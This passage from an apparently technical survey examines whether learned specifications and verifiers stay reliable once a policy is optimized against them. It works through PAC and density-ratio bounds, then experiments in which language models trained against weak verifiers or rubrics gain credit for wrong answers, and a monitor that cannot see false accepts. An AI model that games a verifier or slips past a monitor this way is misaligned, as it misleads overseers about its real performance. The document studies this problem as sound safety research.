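| ε | Random traces needed | Accepted traces only, 2% accepted | Best of 20 | KL = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 369 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1,845 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 18,441 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 184,405 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

Once the first two error limits are small, ten times as many labels cut them to about a tenth. But the KL-based limit falls very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of ε. Even with the exact inequality, guaranteeing an error probability of at most 5% at KL = 2 requires ε to be about 8 × 10^(−20). This is because limiting KL constrains only an average, so a policy can make a few very rare traces far more likely and stay close to D on everything else.

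A KL penalty in the training objective can keep the error below this worst case. Suppose the environment is deterministic and training maximizes the probability that h accepts, minus β times the KL divergence. The optimal distribution is then D with the probability of every accepted trace multiplied by e^(1/β) and the total rescaled to 1. False accepts therefore make up the same share of accepted traces as under D, and the error stays below ε/D(accepted). This guarantee no longer holds if the reward also favours speed, as it does in the office.

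*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares the optimal policies for a true and a learned reward under such a penalty. It bounds the average density ratio between the two policies using the gap between the rewards divided by β. With rewards of 0 or 1, this bound is at most e^(2/β), which is about 55 for β = 0.5 but almost 500 million for β = 0.1.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when rewards have no upper limit. If very large errors in the reward are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the initial policy. An accept-or-reject specification cannot fail in this way because no trace earns more than 1.

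### Graded rewards and average density ratios

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for language models with graded scores. It starts from a reward model with a known mean squared error on a base model's responses, and analyzes how much true reward an algorithm loses by using this imperfect model to choose among responses. If the true and estimated rewards are both 0 or 1, the mean squared error is the probability that they disagree, ε.

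If coverage is measured by the average density ratio under the new policy, A, instead of the largest ratio, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives P(Δ) ≤ √(Aε), which is 0.1 for A = 10 and ε = 0.001. The average is easier to keep small than the maximum, but the square root makes the bound shrink more slowly as the number of labels grows.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection algorithm can always avoid this kind of loss. If A is at least 16, then for any selection algorithm there is a true reward, a reward model with the stated error, and a comparison policy with average ratio at most A, such that the algorithm falls short of the comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(A × mean squared error).

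A high score on the learned reward is no evidence against a loss of true reward. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), best-of-n selection beats a fresh draw on the learned reward with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 99. The same selection can lose about √(n × mean squared error) in true reward. With n = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.001, that is 0.32, ignoring constants and logarithms. For accept-or-reject specifications with the same n and ε = 0.001, the limit of nε is 0.10. This limit is lower because every error in a binary verdict has size 1, so a small mean squared error allows few errors, while a graded reward can have the same mean squared error with many moderate ones.

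### False accepts and false rejects

The PAC bound counts false rejects and false accepts equally, but training a policy to satisfy h limits false rejects and can make false accepts much more common. If a trained policy satisfies h in 99% of its runs, at most 1% of its runs can be false rejects, because h accepts the rest, but all of the accepted runs could be false accepts.

False rejects can still do indirect damage. If the learned formula wrongly rejects every good trace, the policy can find only false accepts. Suppose the formula requires delivery within eight steps. It then rejects the ten-step detour, which the target accepts, and the only runs it accepts in the building are those that cross the decoration.

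*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some experimental support for the asymmetry. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a language model to explain access-control decisions and deliberately degraded the program that scored it. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, overly generous scorers did more damage than overly strict ones, though the size of the difference was uncertain. Errors that didn't change the ranking of explanations did no harm.

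They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues with the opposite result. In training on arithmetic problems, random false negatives hurt more than random false positives. A likely explanation is that, unlike the mistakes of a fixed specification, which always fall on the same traces, random errors fall on different answers each time, so training does not steer the model toward any particular wrong answer.

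### Bounds from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution and predicting under another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the new error with a sum instead of a product. When the target lies in the hypothesis class and the same target labels all traces, their result becomes

P(Δ) ≤ D(Δ) + max |P(Δ′) − D(Δ′)|

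where Δ′ ranges over the disagreement sets of all pairs of specifications in H. The general version has a further term for the smallest combined error that any single hypothesis achieves on the two distributions. That term is zero here because the target itself makes no errors on either.

The second term of this bound can be estimated without labels, by running both policies and looking for the pair of formulas whose rate of disagreement changes most. For the 5.1 million formulas, whose VC dimension is at most 22, the sampling error in the theorem falls to 0.05 with about 4.5 million unlabelled traces from each policy. A fast simulator could generate that many traces, but searching all pairs of formulas would take a lot of computation.

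In the office, the target and the rival disagree on about 0.02% of random runs and on every optimized run, so the second term is at least 0.9998. The bound correctly shows that the PAC guarantee no longer applies. However, more labels reduce only the first term. In the earlier case where somebody keeps only the 2% of traces that h accepts, the second term is 0.98 if H contains a formula that rejects everything. It remains 0.98 even when ε is so small that the density-ratio bound guarantees an error below 1%.

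*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee low error on a new distribution without some assumption about the distance between P and D. The paper considers learners that receive labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. Even if the labelling rule stays the same and some hypothesis in a small class does well on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee low error on the new one. A realizable specification-learning problem meets both conditions, so they are not enough to preserve the PAC guarantee after optimization.

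They also show that closeness alone is not enough. In one example, the points of the old and new distributions alternate along a line, so no interval contains a noticeably larger share of one than of the other. All the old points have label 0 and all the new ones have label 1, so a threshold learned from the old points is wrong on almost all the new ones. Something similar could happen to specifications when the target depends on a proposition missing from the vocabulary, because then no candidate fits both sets of traces.

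A popular remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. The same paper gives pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

### Coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains policies only from recorded runs, so it also has to evaluate one policy with data from another. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the simplest method, which weights each run by its density ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If each action is at most c times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the ratio for a run of H steps can reach c^H. Jiang and Xie call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. If the old policy chose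 actions uniformly at random, c is the number of actions, which gives the 4^10 in the office example.

If a new policy makes no action more than 10% likelier than before, the probability of any ten-step trajectory can grow by a factor of at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6, so a 5% error probability can grow only to 13%. Over 100 steps, the same change per action allows a factor of almost 14,000.

For many problems the exponential bound is too pessimistic. In Jiang and Xie's example of a world with one state and two actions, a moderate amount of random data is enough to evaluate any policy, even though the ratio for whole runs doubles with each step. Evaluating a new policy depends on whether the data cover the individual states and actions it uses.

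This distinction bears directly on labels for whole traces. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner that sees only the total reward of each run and has to infer the reward of each step. They prove that the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · ln(|R|/δ) / m )

where R is the class of candidate reward functions, m is the number of runs, and C_sa is the largest density ratio for a single step's state and action. C_sa is never larger than the ratio for whole runs and can be exponentially smaller. In the world with one state and two actions it is 2, whatever the length of the run.

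The theorem assumes that the total reward is a sum of rewards for individual states and actions. A specification satisfies this only if the state also records enough history to evaluate every candidate specification, such as whether the robot broke a decoration before it had coffee. The constants and powers of H in the theorem's bound also matter for short runs. If the unstated constant is 1 and the class contains 5.1 million candidates, the theorem requires fewer runs than the whole-run ratio bound to limit the prediction error to 5% in the two-action world only if each run has at least 18 steps.

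The single-step ratio in the office is hardly smaller. Only one action sequence reaches the office in eight steps, so the random robot makes the final move on the eighth step with probability 4^(−8). The optimized policy makes it every time, so the ratio is 65,536.

Offline reinforcement learning also distinguishes between data that cover one good policy and data that cover all policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about the first case. If the data cover every state and action that the optimal policy uses, a suitable algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a sample whose size is proportional to the largest density ratio. If that ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

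For the refinement loop, the guarantee has to cover every policy in the class, not just the good one. As Jia and colleagues note, ordinary training may choose any of these policies once the learner has fixed a reward function. Demonstrations that avoid every decoration, for instance, do not cover the shortcut.

According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another difficulty is that nobody can compute the ratio for the optimal policy from the data, because that policy is unknown. A designer who has already trained a policy on a learned specification can compute the density ratio of any recorded run, provided the action probabilities of that policy and of the one that generated the data are available. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the run's ratio is the product of the ratios for its actions. A large ratio shows that the PAC bound offers no assurance for that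 run, but it does not show that the run is a false accept.

### How likely is failure?

The proofs above assume the worst possible P. A training algorithm searches for traces that h accepts, not specifically for traces in the disagreement set, and many of the traces it finds may also satisfy the target. The proofs therefore show that failure is possible, but not that it is typical.

General theorems about reward hacking leave the same gap. A learned reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two results by Skalse and colleagues. If the set of available policies includes a continuous region, every learned reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one is hackable. If the set is finite, some non-equivalent rewards are not hackable, except in degenerate cases. Hackability guarantees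 only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will make it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training does move towards false accepts. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which is also how the rival formula relates to the target. Training follows the gradient of the acceptance probability. Let G be the correct responses, F the false accepts and N the rejected responses, and let q be the share of false accepts among accepted responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. Then q grows exactly when

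(s_F − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_F − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also tend to favour false accepts over correct responses.

In the simplest policy, with one adjustable weight for each of the three groups, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The share of false accepts then grows only if it is already above one half. A robot that starts by acting randomly in the office has a share of 195/196, so training would increase it. With the same formula and building, a robot that starts by imitating a careful demonstrator might have a share of 1%, and training would reduce it.

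Someone who sees only the checker's verdicts cannot tell whether some of the accepted responses are wrong, because Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record has the same probability distribution either way. The harm can also appear late. When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-n selection to school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

### When low error carries over

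Sometimes the environment makes the disagreement harmless. If a locked door keeps the robot away from all decorations until it has coffee, no policy can produce a trace on which the rival and the target differ. Roy and Huang call two such formulas equivalent relative to the environment, and their learner can search for a feasible trace that separates them. If a complete search finds none, the formulas agree under every policy in that environment. Finding none among random runs is much weaker evidence. Either way, the formulas may disagree in a new building that has no locked door.

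Error also stays low after optimization when the example distribution covers whatever the policy can do. Suppose only two of the ten steps offer a real choice among four actions, and chance in the environment decides the rest. The density ratio is then at most 16 for any policy, so 5,901 random traces guarantee an error of at most 5% after any amount of optimization. Short tasks, few choices and exploration that tries every action all help keep the ratio small. The limits for best-of-n selection and filtered traces also guarantee low error when optimization is weak, meaning that n is small compared with 1/ε or that h accepts a large share of ordinary traces.

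In the remaining case, errors depend on the lengths of traces rather than their probabilities. In a deterministic environment with discounted rewards, the optimal policy produces the shortest trace that h accepts. If every false accept takes longer than some correct delivery, the optimal policy makes no errors. In the office, moving the decoration from the direct route to the middle of the other row makes this true. The rival still ignores decorations and still has an error of about 16% on coin-toss traces, but the policy trained on it now satisfies the target every time.

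The requirements people care about often make a task slower or harder. A rule against breaking decorations affects the fastest route only when a decoration is in the way. If the formula omits the rule, the route through the decoration is a false accept, and it is faster than any route that obeys the rule. Omitting a requirement that is hard to meet is therefore more dangerous than the probability of the resulting error under D suggests.

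## Experiments on specifications that pass random tests

A designer can test a learned formula on fresh random traces before training a policy on it. Roy and Huang built such a test into their learner. It exposed every wrong formula when the test traces were arbitrary sequences, but very few when the traces came from an agent acting at random in a simulated environment.

### The certification test

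A person labels up to P fresh traces for the learner's final formula, which fails at the first disagreement. Because the formula is fixed before anyone draws the traces, the Occam bound applies with |H| = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, either some trace exposes the formula or its error is at most

ln(1/δ) / P

For δ = 0.05, 60 tests give an error limit of 0.05 and 300 tests give 0.01. A formula whose error exceeds the limit has at least a 95% chance of failing a test, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the formulas that pass are within the limit. If a learner returned only formulas with an error of 0.06, about 2% of them would pass 60 tests, and all of those would exceed the limit.

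To obtain wrong formulas, Roy and Huang ran a shortened version of their search. It compares the current formula with only three rivals at a time and stops when no trace separates that formula from any of the three, even if other rivals remain. They used 36 targets, four ways of ranking the rivals and five random seeds, for a total of 720 runs. A program with access to the target supplied the labels, so every label was correct. They then compared the final formulas exhaustively with the targets to find which were wrong.

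In 400 runs, any sequence of propositions counted as a trace. The test traces had five steps on average, and every combination of propositions was equally likely at each step. The other 320 runs used an office building with 108 cells, a taxi simulation, and DoorKey, a pair of small grids where the agent needs a key to open a door. In these environments, the test traces came from uniformly random actions, with an average of ten actions per trace. A formula counted as wrong only if it differed from the target on some trace that the environment allows. In the taxi simulation, for instance, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" count as the same rule, because no delivery can happen without a pickup.

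| Source of traces | Runs | Wrong formulas | Exposed within 60 tests | Exposed within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary sequences | 400 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Office | 140 | 105 | not reported separately | 6 |
| DoorKey | 120 | 15 | not reported separately | 15 |
| Taxi | 60 | 15 | not reported separately | 0 |
| All environments | 320 | 135 | 3 | 21 |

On arbitrary sequences, 30 tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas, which suggests that most of them had errors of 5% or more. In the environments, 114 wrong formulas passed all 300 tests. Their estimated error over 20,000 random rollouts was at most 0.2%, so the certificates were correct. A formula with an error of 0.2% has an 11% chance of failing at least one of 60 tests and a 45% chance of failing at least one of 300. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 labelled rollouts.

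### Why random rollouts miss the differences

In an arbitrary sequence, each proposition holds at half of the steps, so coffee, office visits and broken decorations turn up in every possible order. In the simulated building, only a few of the 108 cells have a label. The agent starts in a room three cells wide, separated from the rest of the building by walls and doorways. Ten random moves typically take it about three cells from its start, and many rollouts end before it reaches a labeled cell.

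A trace without a delivery cannot separate two formulas that both require one, because both reject it. To distinguish the office-robot target from a formula that ignores decorations, a rollout has to include a delivery and a decoration broken before the first coffee. The taxi must likewise find its passenger, use the pickup action, drive to the destination and use the dropoff action. DoorKey's grids are only five or six cells on each side, so a random agent probably finds the key often enough for 300 rollouts to expose the wrong formulas.

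Deliberately searching for differences works much better. When the learner compared its formula with every remaining alternative, all 320 environment runs ended with a correct formula and used fewer than four extra labels on average.

The count of 135 overstates the variety of the evidence. The runs share 16 targets, so many of them may have returned the same wrong formula, and 105 of the failures came from the office. The paper does not report how many of the disagreements were false accepts. Most importantly, nobody optimized a policy against any of these formulas, so the experiment shows that they disagree with the target on traces the agent can produce, but not that a trained policy would produce those traces.

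### A controller whose behaviour drifts

Blohm did change an agent's behaviour, but by adding random actions, not by optimization. The agent was the trained cart-pole controller from which Blohm had mined specifications, using the sample sizes given earlier. One specification limits how far the pole may tilt and the cart may move. Four others (Balanced, Angle, Position and Combined) require the system to recover quickly after a disturbance.

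Blohm then simulated 20 sequences of 20,000 runs each. In ten, the controller behaved normally for 10,000 runs, and then the share of random actions rose smoothly from zero to 10%. In the other ten, the share rose by half a percentage point after every 1,000 runs.

A running score tracked each specification. Every run that violated the specification added 0.69 to the score, every other run subtracted 0.01, and the score could not fall below zero. A score above 1.75 triggered an alarm, so three violations within 35 runs were enough. The score tends to rise when more than about 1.4% of runs violate the specification.

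No specification raised an alarm while the controller behaved normally, which it did in 110,000 runs across the two designs. At a violation rate of 1%, the limit the guarantee allows, clusters of three violations would have occurred dozens of times, so the actual rate was probably much lower.

| Specification | Mean share of random actions at first alarm, smooth drift | Mean share at first alarm, stepwise drift | Alarm before the first system failure |
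|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on angle and position | 1.23% | 0.85% | 19 of 20 |
| Angle | 1.42% | 1.05% | 19 of 20 |
| Combined | 1.84% | 1.40% | 18 of 20 |
| Position | 2.60% | 1.75% | 18 of 20 |
| Balanced | 5.22% | 3.20% | 3 of 20 |

(Blohm describes Combined as the conjunction of the other three recovery specifications. On the same runs it should then have raised its alarm no later than Angle did, so the figures and the description do not quite match.)

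Taking random actions in 1.2% of steps, or about six times in a 500-step run, made violations of the simplest specification noticeably more frequent. The guarantee of at most 1% therefore applies only to the original controller, not to a slightly different one, even in the same environment.

Balanced passed the same mining procedure with the same guarantee, yet the system failed before the alarm sounded in 17 of 20 sequences. The guarantee covers only false alarms on normal runs.

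Blohm repeated the experiment with specifications mined from a tenth of the runs. With about 680 runs instead of 6,824, the simple template raised false alarms in nearly all of the smooth-drift sequences. This is unsurprising, because the thesis's formula only limits the violation rate to about 8% for that many runs. The recovery template still raised no false alarms with about 104,000 runs instead of a million, which fits the earlier finding that the bound on its VC dimension is loose.

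The experiment covers one controller in a simple simulation, and Blohm presents it as an illustration rather than as evidence for the theorem. The change it tests is also easy to detect, because random actions make violations more common and the monitor counts violations. A policy trained to satisfy the specification would make violations rarer, so the same monitor would raise no alarm however many false accepts the policy produced.

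### Reward machines that learn from their own policies

Reward functions that depend on the conditions of their design are an old problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts who adjust a reward function by hand can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with other algorithms. Programs that learn reward machines in a loop with policy training automate part of this adjustment.

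Parac and colleagues tested such a program, Prob-IRM, with unreliable sensors. The tasks were to make deliveries and visit locations in randomly generated office maps, and to touch moving coloured balls in a certain order in a simulation. As in their earlier work, the program was given the true outcome of each episode. On most tasks, the final policies earned about as much true reward as policies trained on a hand-written machine. The main exception was the task of visiting four office locations in sequence with sensors that were wrong 20% of the time, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. Optimizing a policy against a learned specification can evidently work well if the true outcome of every run is available to correct the specification.

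When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine led to better policies than the hand-written one, so a difference from the intended machine is not always harmful. False sensor readings could push the hand-written machine into its accepting state too early and end the episode, and the learned machine was less prone to this.

In the same experiments, the learned machine depended strongly on the policy that supplied its examples. In the coffee task, a robot that moves at random breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee. When all examples had equal weight, the first machine contained only the rule against breaking decorations. The examples became more informative once the policy had learned to avoid decorations. Giving more weight to rare outcomes sped up this process.

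Later in training, when the policy follows only a few paths, Prob-IRM adds artificial traces generated from the current machine. On a task with four coloured balls and sensors that were wrong 20% of the time, training converged much faster with these traces than without them. Because the current machine labels each artificial trace, the traces help the program retain a rule that no longer appears in recent runs, but they cannot show that the rule is wrong.

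Parac and colleagues consider the narrowing of the traces an advantage because it makes the program less likely to switch back and forth between two machines. It is a drawback for anyone inspecting traces for false accepts, because the machine may look settled even if it is wrong, once the policy has stopped producing traces that could contradict it.

### Verifiers before and during training

Studies of language models measure the harm more directly. During training, a verifier, which is a program or second model, scores the policy's answers, and the policy learns to earn high scores. Most of these verifiers are very different from a six-node formula, but the studies are relevant because they compare a verifier's accuracy on fixed answers with its reliability when a policy is trained to satisfy it.

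In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Their basic verifier compared answers using hand-written rules. Over 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected about 14% of correct answers, so they had a small language model recheck every rejected answer. On fixed data, fine-tuning the small model raised the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%.

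The fine-tuned model was a worse verifier during training than the model without fine-tuning. After about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave rose well above those from GPT-4o, the reference, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The best policy from that run averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for training with the verifier without fine-tuning and 55.0 for training with the rules alone.

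A third model, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, shows that a verifier can be more accurate on fixed data and still be reliable in training. It was more accurate than both of the others, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training. However, one successful run does not prove a verifier safe. The model without fine-tuning caused no visible trouble in training, yet it often accepted wrong answers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had constructed to fool it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find such answers by itself.

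Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the errors across checkpoints. Their verifiers marked medical and scientific answers against written checklists, and three stronger models formed the reference panel. On fixed answers, the weaker verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical checklist items and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger verifier agreed on 92% of each.

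Every 25 iterations, they looked at the items for which the policy had newly gained credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score kept rising until near the end. The panel's models can also make mistakes, although the panel agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

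Even with the stronger verifier, judges preferred the trained model only when they used the checklists. Judges without them preferred the original model, because the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The checklists had left out some of what makes an answer good. This may be the study's most relevant result for small specifications, because a formula that omits a clause has the same defect even when a program evaluates it perfectly.

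Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model to explain access-control decisions. The decisions followed rules simple enough for a program to compute the correct reasons in all 124,416 possible cases, so the experiment did not rely on fallible judges. Before training, they used a prepared set of good and bad explanations to measure how far each degraded verifier's scores were, on average, from the true scores. The policy's true score before training was 0.731.

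| Verifier used in training | Average gap on prepared explanations | Score it gave after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | same as true score | 0.871 (mean of two runs) |
| Checks whether the cited facts are enough to fix the decision | 0.24 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks only whether the true reasons appear | 0.09 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.63 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

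For the verifier that checks only whether the true reasons appear, the gap grew from 0.09 on the prepared explanations to 0.28 after training. The verifier that checks only the decision had a much larger gap from the start but did less damage, because it soon gave nearly all answers full marks and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The size of a verifier's error on fixed data therefore poorly predicted the harm from training with it.

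The rate of ranking mistakes and whether the verifier was too generous or too strict were together a better guide. Arunkumar and colleagues could use these measures and a short pilot run to predict which kind of failure would follow. This worked on explanations that they had deliberately varied from faithful to useless, and a random sample of the untrained model's answers might have contained few informative ones. The first degraded verifier in the table did damage in all ten replication runs. The size of the damage varied, but it exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. All the policies were models with about four billion parameters, trained with a single method.

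Results like these are still rare. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers. The same review cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) likewise reports that, on a synthetic task with known rewards, a trained verifier had poor accuracy on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

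### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here learned a small specification from labelled traces and then optimized a policy against it without further correction. Roy and Huang measured hidden disagreement but trained no policy. Blohm measured the effect of changed behaviour, but the changes were random. The language-model studies measured harm after optimization, but their verifiers were either large models or scoring programs that the researchers had deliberately degraded. Parac and colleagues trained policies on small learned machines, but their program received the true outcome of every episode and could revise the machine. A person who labels a few hundred traces and then leaves the training to run provides no such correction.

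Robotics has the same gap. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, reports that little work has been done on how far a policy can be optimized against a learned verifier. It suggests training a policy with one verifier and scoring it with others not used in training.

For small formulas, a simulation could use the target itself as the independent check. Roy and Huang's environments have at most 154 states, so a program could compute an optimal policy for each of the 114 formulas that passed 300 tests and check whether the policy's traces satisfy the target. Some of these formulas are probably harmless, because their errors are false rejects or because every false accept takes longer than a correct run, but the share that is harmful is unknown.

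## Guarantees that do not depend on a fixed trace distribution

The 369 labels in the Occam bound limit error under a single distribution, but a policy in training keeps changing the distribution of its traces. A finite class also supports guarantees that hold for any sequence of traces, even one that a training algorithm produces in response to the learned specification. Each guarantee has a drawback, such as requiring labels on demand or allowing failures that somebody has to correct. The numbers below again use the class of 5.1 million formulas and δ = 0.05, except where noted.

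### Identifying the target exactly

If the learned specification is equivalent to the target, the disagreement set is empty, so no policy can produce a false accept. Density ratios also stop mattering, because they multiply an error of zero.

Random traces can achieve this if no two rules in the class are too similar. Let the separation γ be the smallest probability under D with which two non-equivalent specifications in the class disagree. A specification that is not equivalent to the target then fits m random traces with probability at most (1 − γ)^m. By the union bound, every consistent specification is equivalent to the target with probability at least 1 − δ if

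m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / γ

This is the Occam bound with ε = γ. It gives an exact result because an error below γ can only be zero.

In an environment, γ can be tiny. Two formulas may differ only on runs that a random agent almost never makes, and the probability of any particular run shrinks exponentially with its length. Some wrong formulas that passed certification in Roy and Huang's environments had an estimated error of at most 0.2%. If γ is 0.002, identification takes about 9,200 labels. In the small room where the robot can cross a decoration, the target and its rival disagree on 195 of 1,048,576 equally likely action sequences, so the bound is at least 99,000 labels.

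Any two formulas that differ on some ten-step run in that room differ on at least one action sequence, so γ is at least 4^(−10), and 19.3 million labels are enough. The density-ratio argument required 387 million because its target error was 0.05/4^10, but in this room any error below 1/4^10 is already zero. Labelling every possible run once would take fewer labels than either bound.

Random exploration is less likely to find the traces that matter when tasks are longer. When Roy and Huang gave their learner deliberately wrong hints about the target, some conflicted with the target only on traces of 14 to 26 steps. If only one sequence of 13 moves led to such a trace, with four possible actions at each move, a random agent would find it about once in 67 million attempts.

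This guarantee requires a realizable target, correct labels and a known lower bound on γ. A designer cannot determine γ from the labelled sample and has to work it out from a model of the environment.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a setting with no distribution over examples. Traces arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each trace's label before finding out whether the prediction was right. An adversary may choose the traces and their order, so the mistake bound also covers traces from a policy that changes after every label.

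The learner keeps a list of all candidates that fit the labels so far and predicts by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the candidates on the list were wrong too, and the learner deletes them. The target always stays on the list. After k mistakes, the list therefore contains at least one candidate and at most |H|/2^k, which gives

number of mistakes ≤ log₂|H|

For 5.1 million formulas, the vote can make at most 22 mistakes, however many traces arrive.

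The bound does not limit when these mistakes happen. Littlestone notes that the same example could come up any number of times before a new one exposes an error. A robot might follow one safe route for a million runs and break a decoration on the next. The learner also needs feedback on its mistakes. If a person inspects each run with probability 1%, regardless of what happens in it, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 2,200, because only about one mistake in a hundred leads to a correction.

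The vote may not be a small formula either. Suppose the remaining candidates are F f, F g and F n, with two nodes each. Their vote accepts a trace if at least two of the three propositions occur in it. The formula (F f ∧ (F g ∨ F n)) ∨ (F g ∧ F n) expresses this vote with 14 nodes. With millions of candidates, the vote is a program that evaluates all of them, and nobody can read it to check what it requires.

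A learner that returns any consistent formula can make far more mistakes. Each mistake is guaranteed to eliminate only the current formula, so the limit is |H| − 1. Suppose a class has a million formulas, each accepting exactly one trace. The learner picks a formula, the policy produces the trace it accepts, and the person rejects that trace. This can happen 999,999 times. Policy optimization makes this worst case more likely because it steers the policy toward traces that the current formula accepts.

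On the same class, the vote makes at most one mistake. While three or more candidates remain, it rejects every trace, so its only possible mistake is to reject the correct one. But a policy cannot learn to satisfy a vote that rejects every trace, so the bound on mistakes does not guarantee that the robot will ever complete the task.

### Littlestone dimension

The vote is not always the best strategy. Littlestone gives a class of nine rules on which the vote can make three mistakes, while another algorithm never makes more than two.

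The best possible limit on a learner's mistakes can be found by considering an adversary who chooses traces from a tree. Each branching point holds a trace and has one branch for "accept" and one for "reject", and the labels along every path from top to bottom fit some rule in the class. The adversary starts with the trace at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the opposite label, and repeats this at each trace it reaches. If every path has d branching points, the learner makes d mistakes. *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata* (Zhou, 2024) defines the Littlestone dimension of a class as the depth of the largest such tree.

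Littlestone's optimal algorithm never makes more mistakes than this dimension. For each new trace, it splits the remaining candidates into those that accept it and those that reject it, and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the list before the split, because joining their trees under the new trace would give a deeper tree. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one.

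The Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and log₂|H|, so it is at most 68 for four-state automata over three propositions and at most 11,893 for five-state automata over ten.

The rule "always stay more than α metres from people", where α is a real number, has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can always present a run whose closest approach to a person is the midpoint of the remaining range for α, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this with half the range. If α is instead rounded to one of 1,024 values a centimetre apart, the adversary can force at most ten mistakes.

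### Abstaining instead of erring

Twenty-two mistakes may be too many if each one injures someone. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework in which the learner may answer "I don't know" and then sees the correct label. The learner must not give wrong answers, and the theory limits how often it can abstain. As in Littlestone's setting, an adversary may choose the inputs.

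They designed it for agents whose own choices determine what they observe. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network and wants the cheapest path. It takes the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a cost formula to what it has seen. The formula estimates that the top path costs 14, but it actually costs 12, so the agent keeps to the middle path and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. An agent that recognizes its data do not determine the top path's cost would try that path.

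For a finite class, the enumeration algorithm answers only when all remaining candidates agree. After each abstention, the learner sees a label that eliminates at least one candidate, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times, or about 5.1 million times for the formulas. Some classes reach this limit. On a class of rules that each accept one of 2^n inputs, the learner may need 2^n − 1 examples before it can be sure (*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, 2015), while Littlestone's vote makes one mistake.

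Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of abstentions enormously. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports a result by Sayedi and colleagues that k permitted mistakes lower the limit on abstentions to

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

For k = 1, a simple rule achieves this. When a new trace divides the candidates into two groups, the learner abstains if the smaller group has at least √|H| members. The label then eliminates at least √|H| candidates, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times. If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, the learner answers with the larger group. If that answer is wrong, fewer than √|H| candidates remain, and the learner can finish with the enumeration algorithm.

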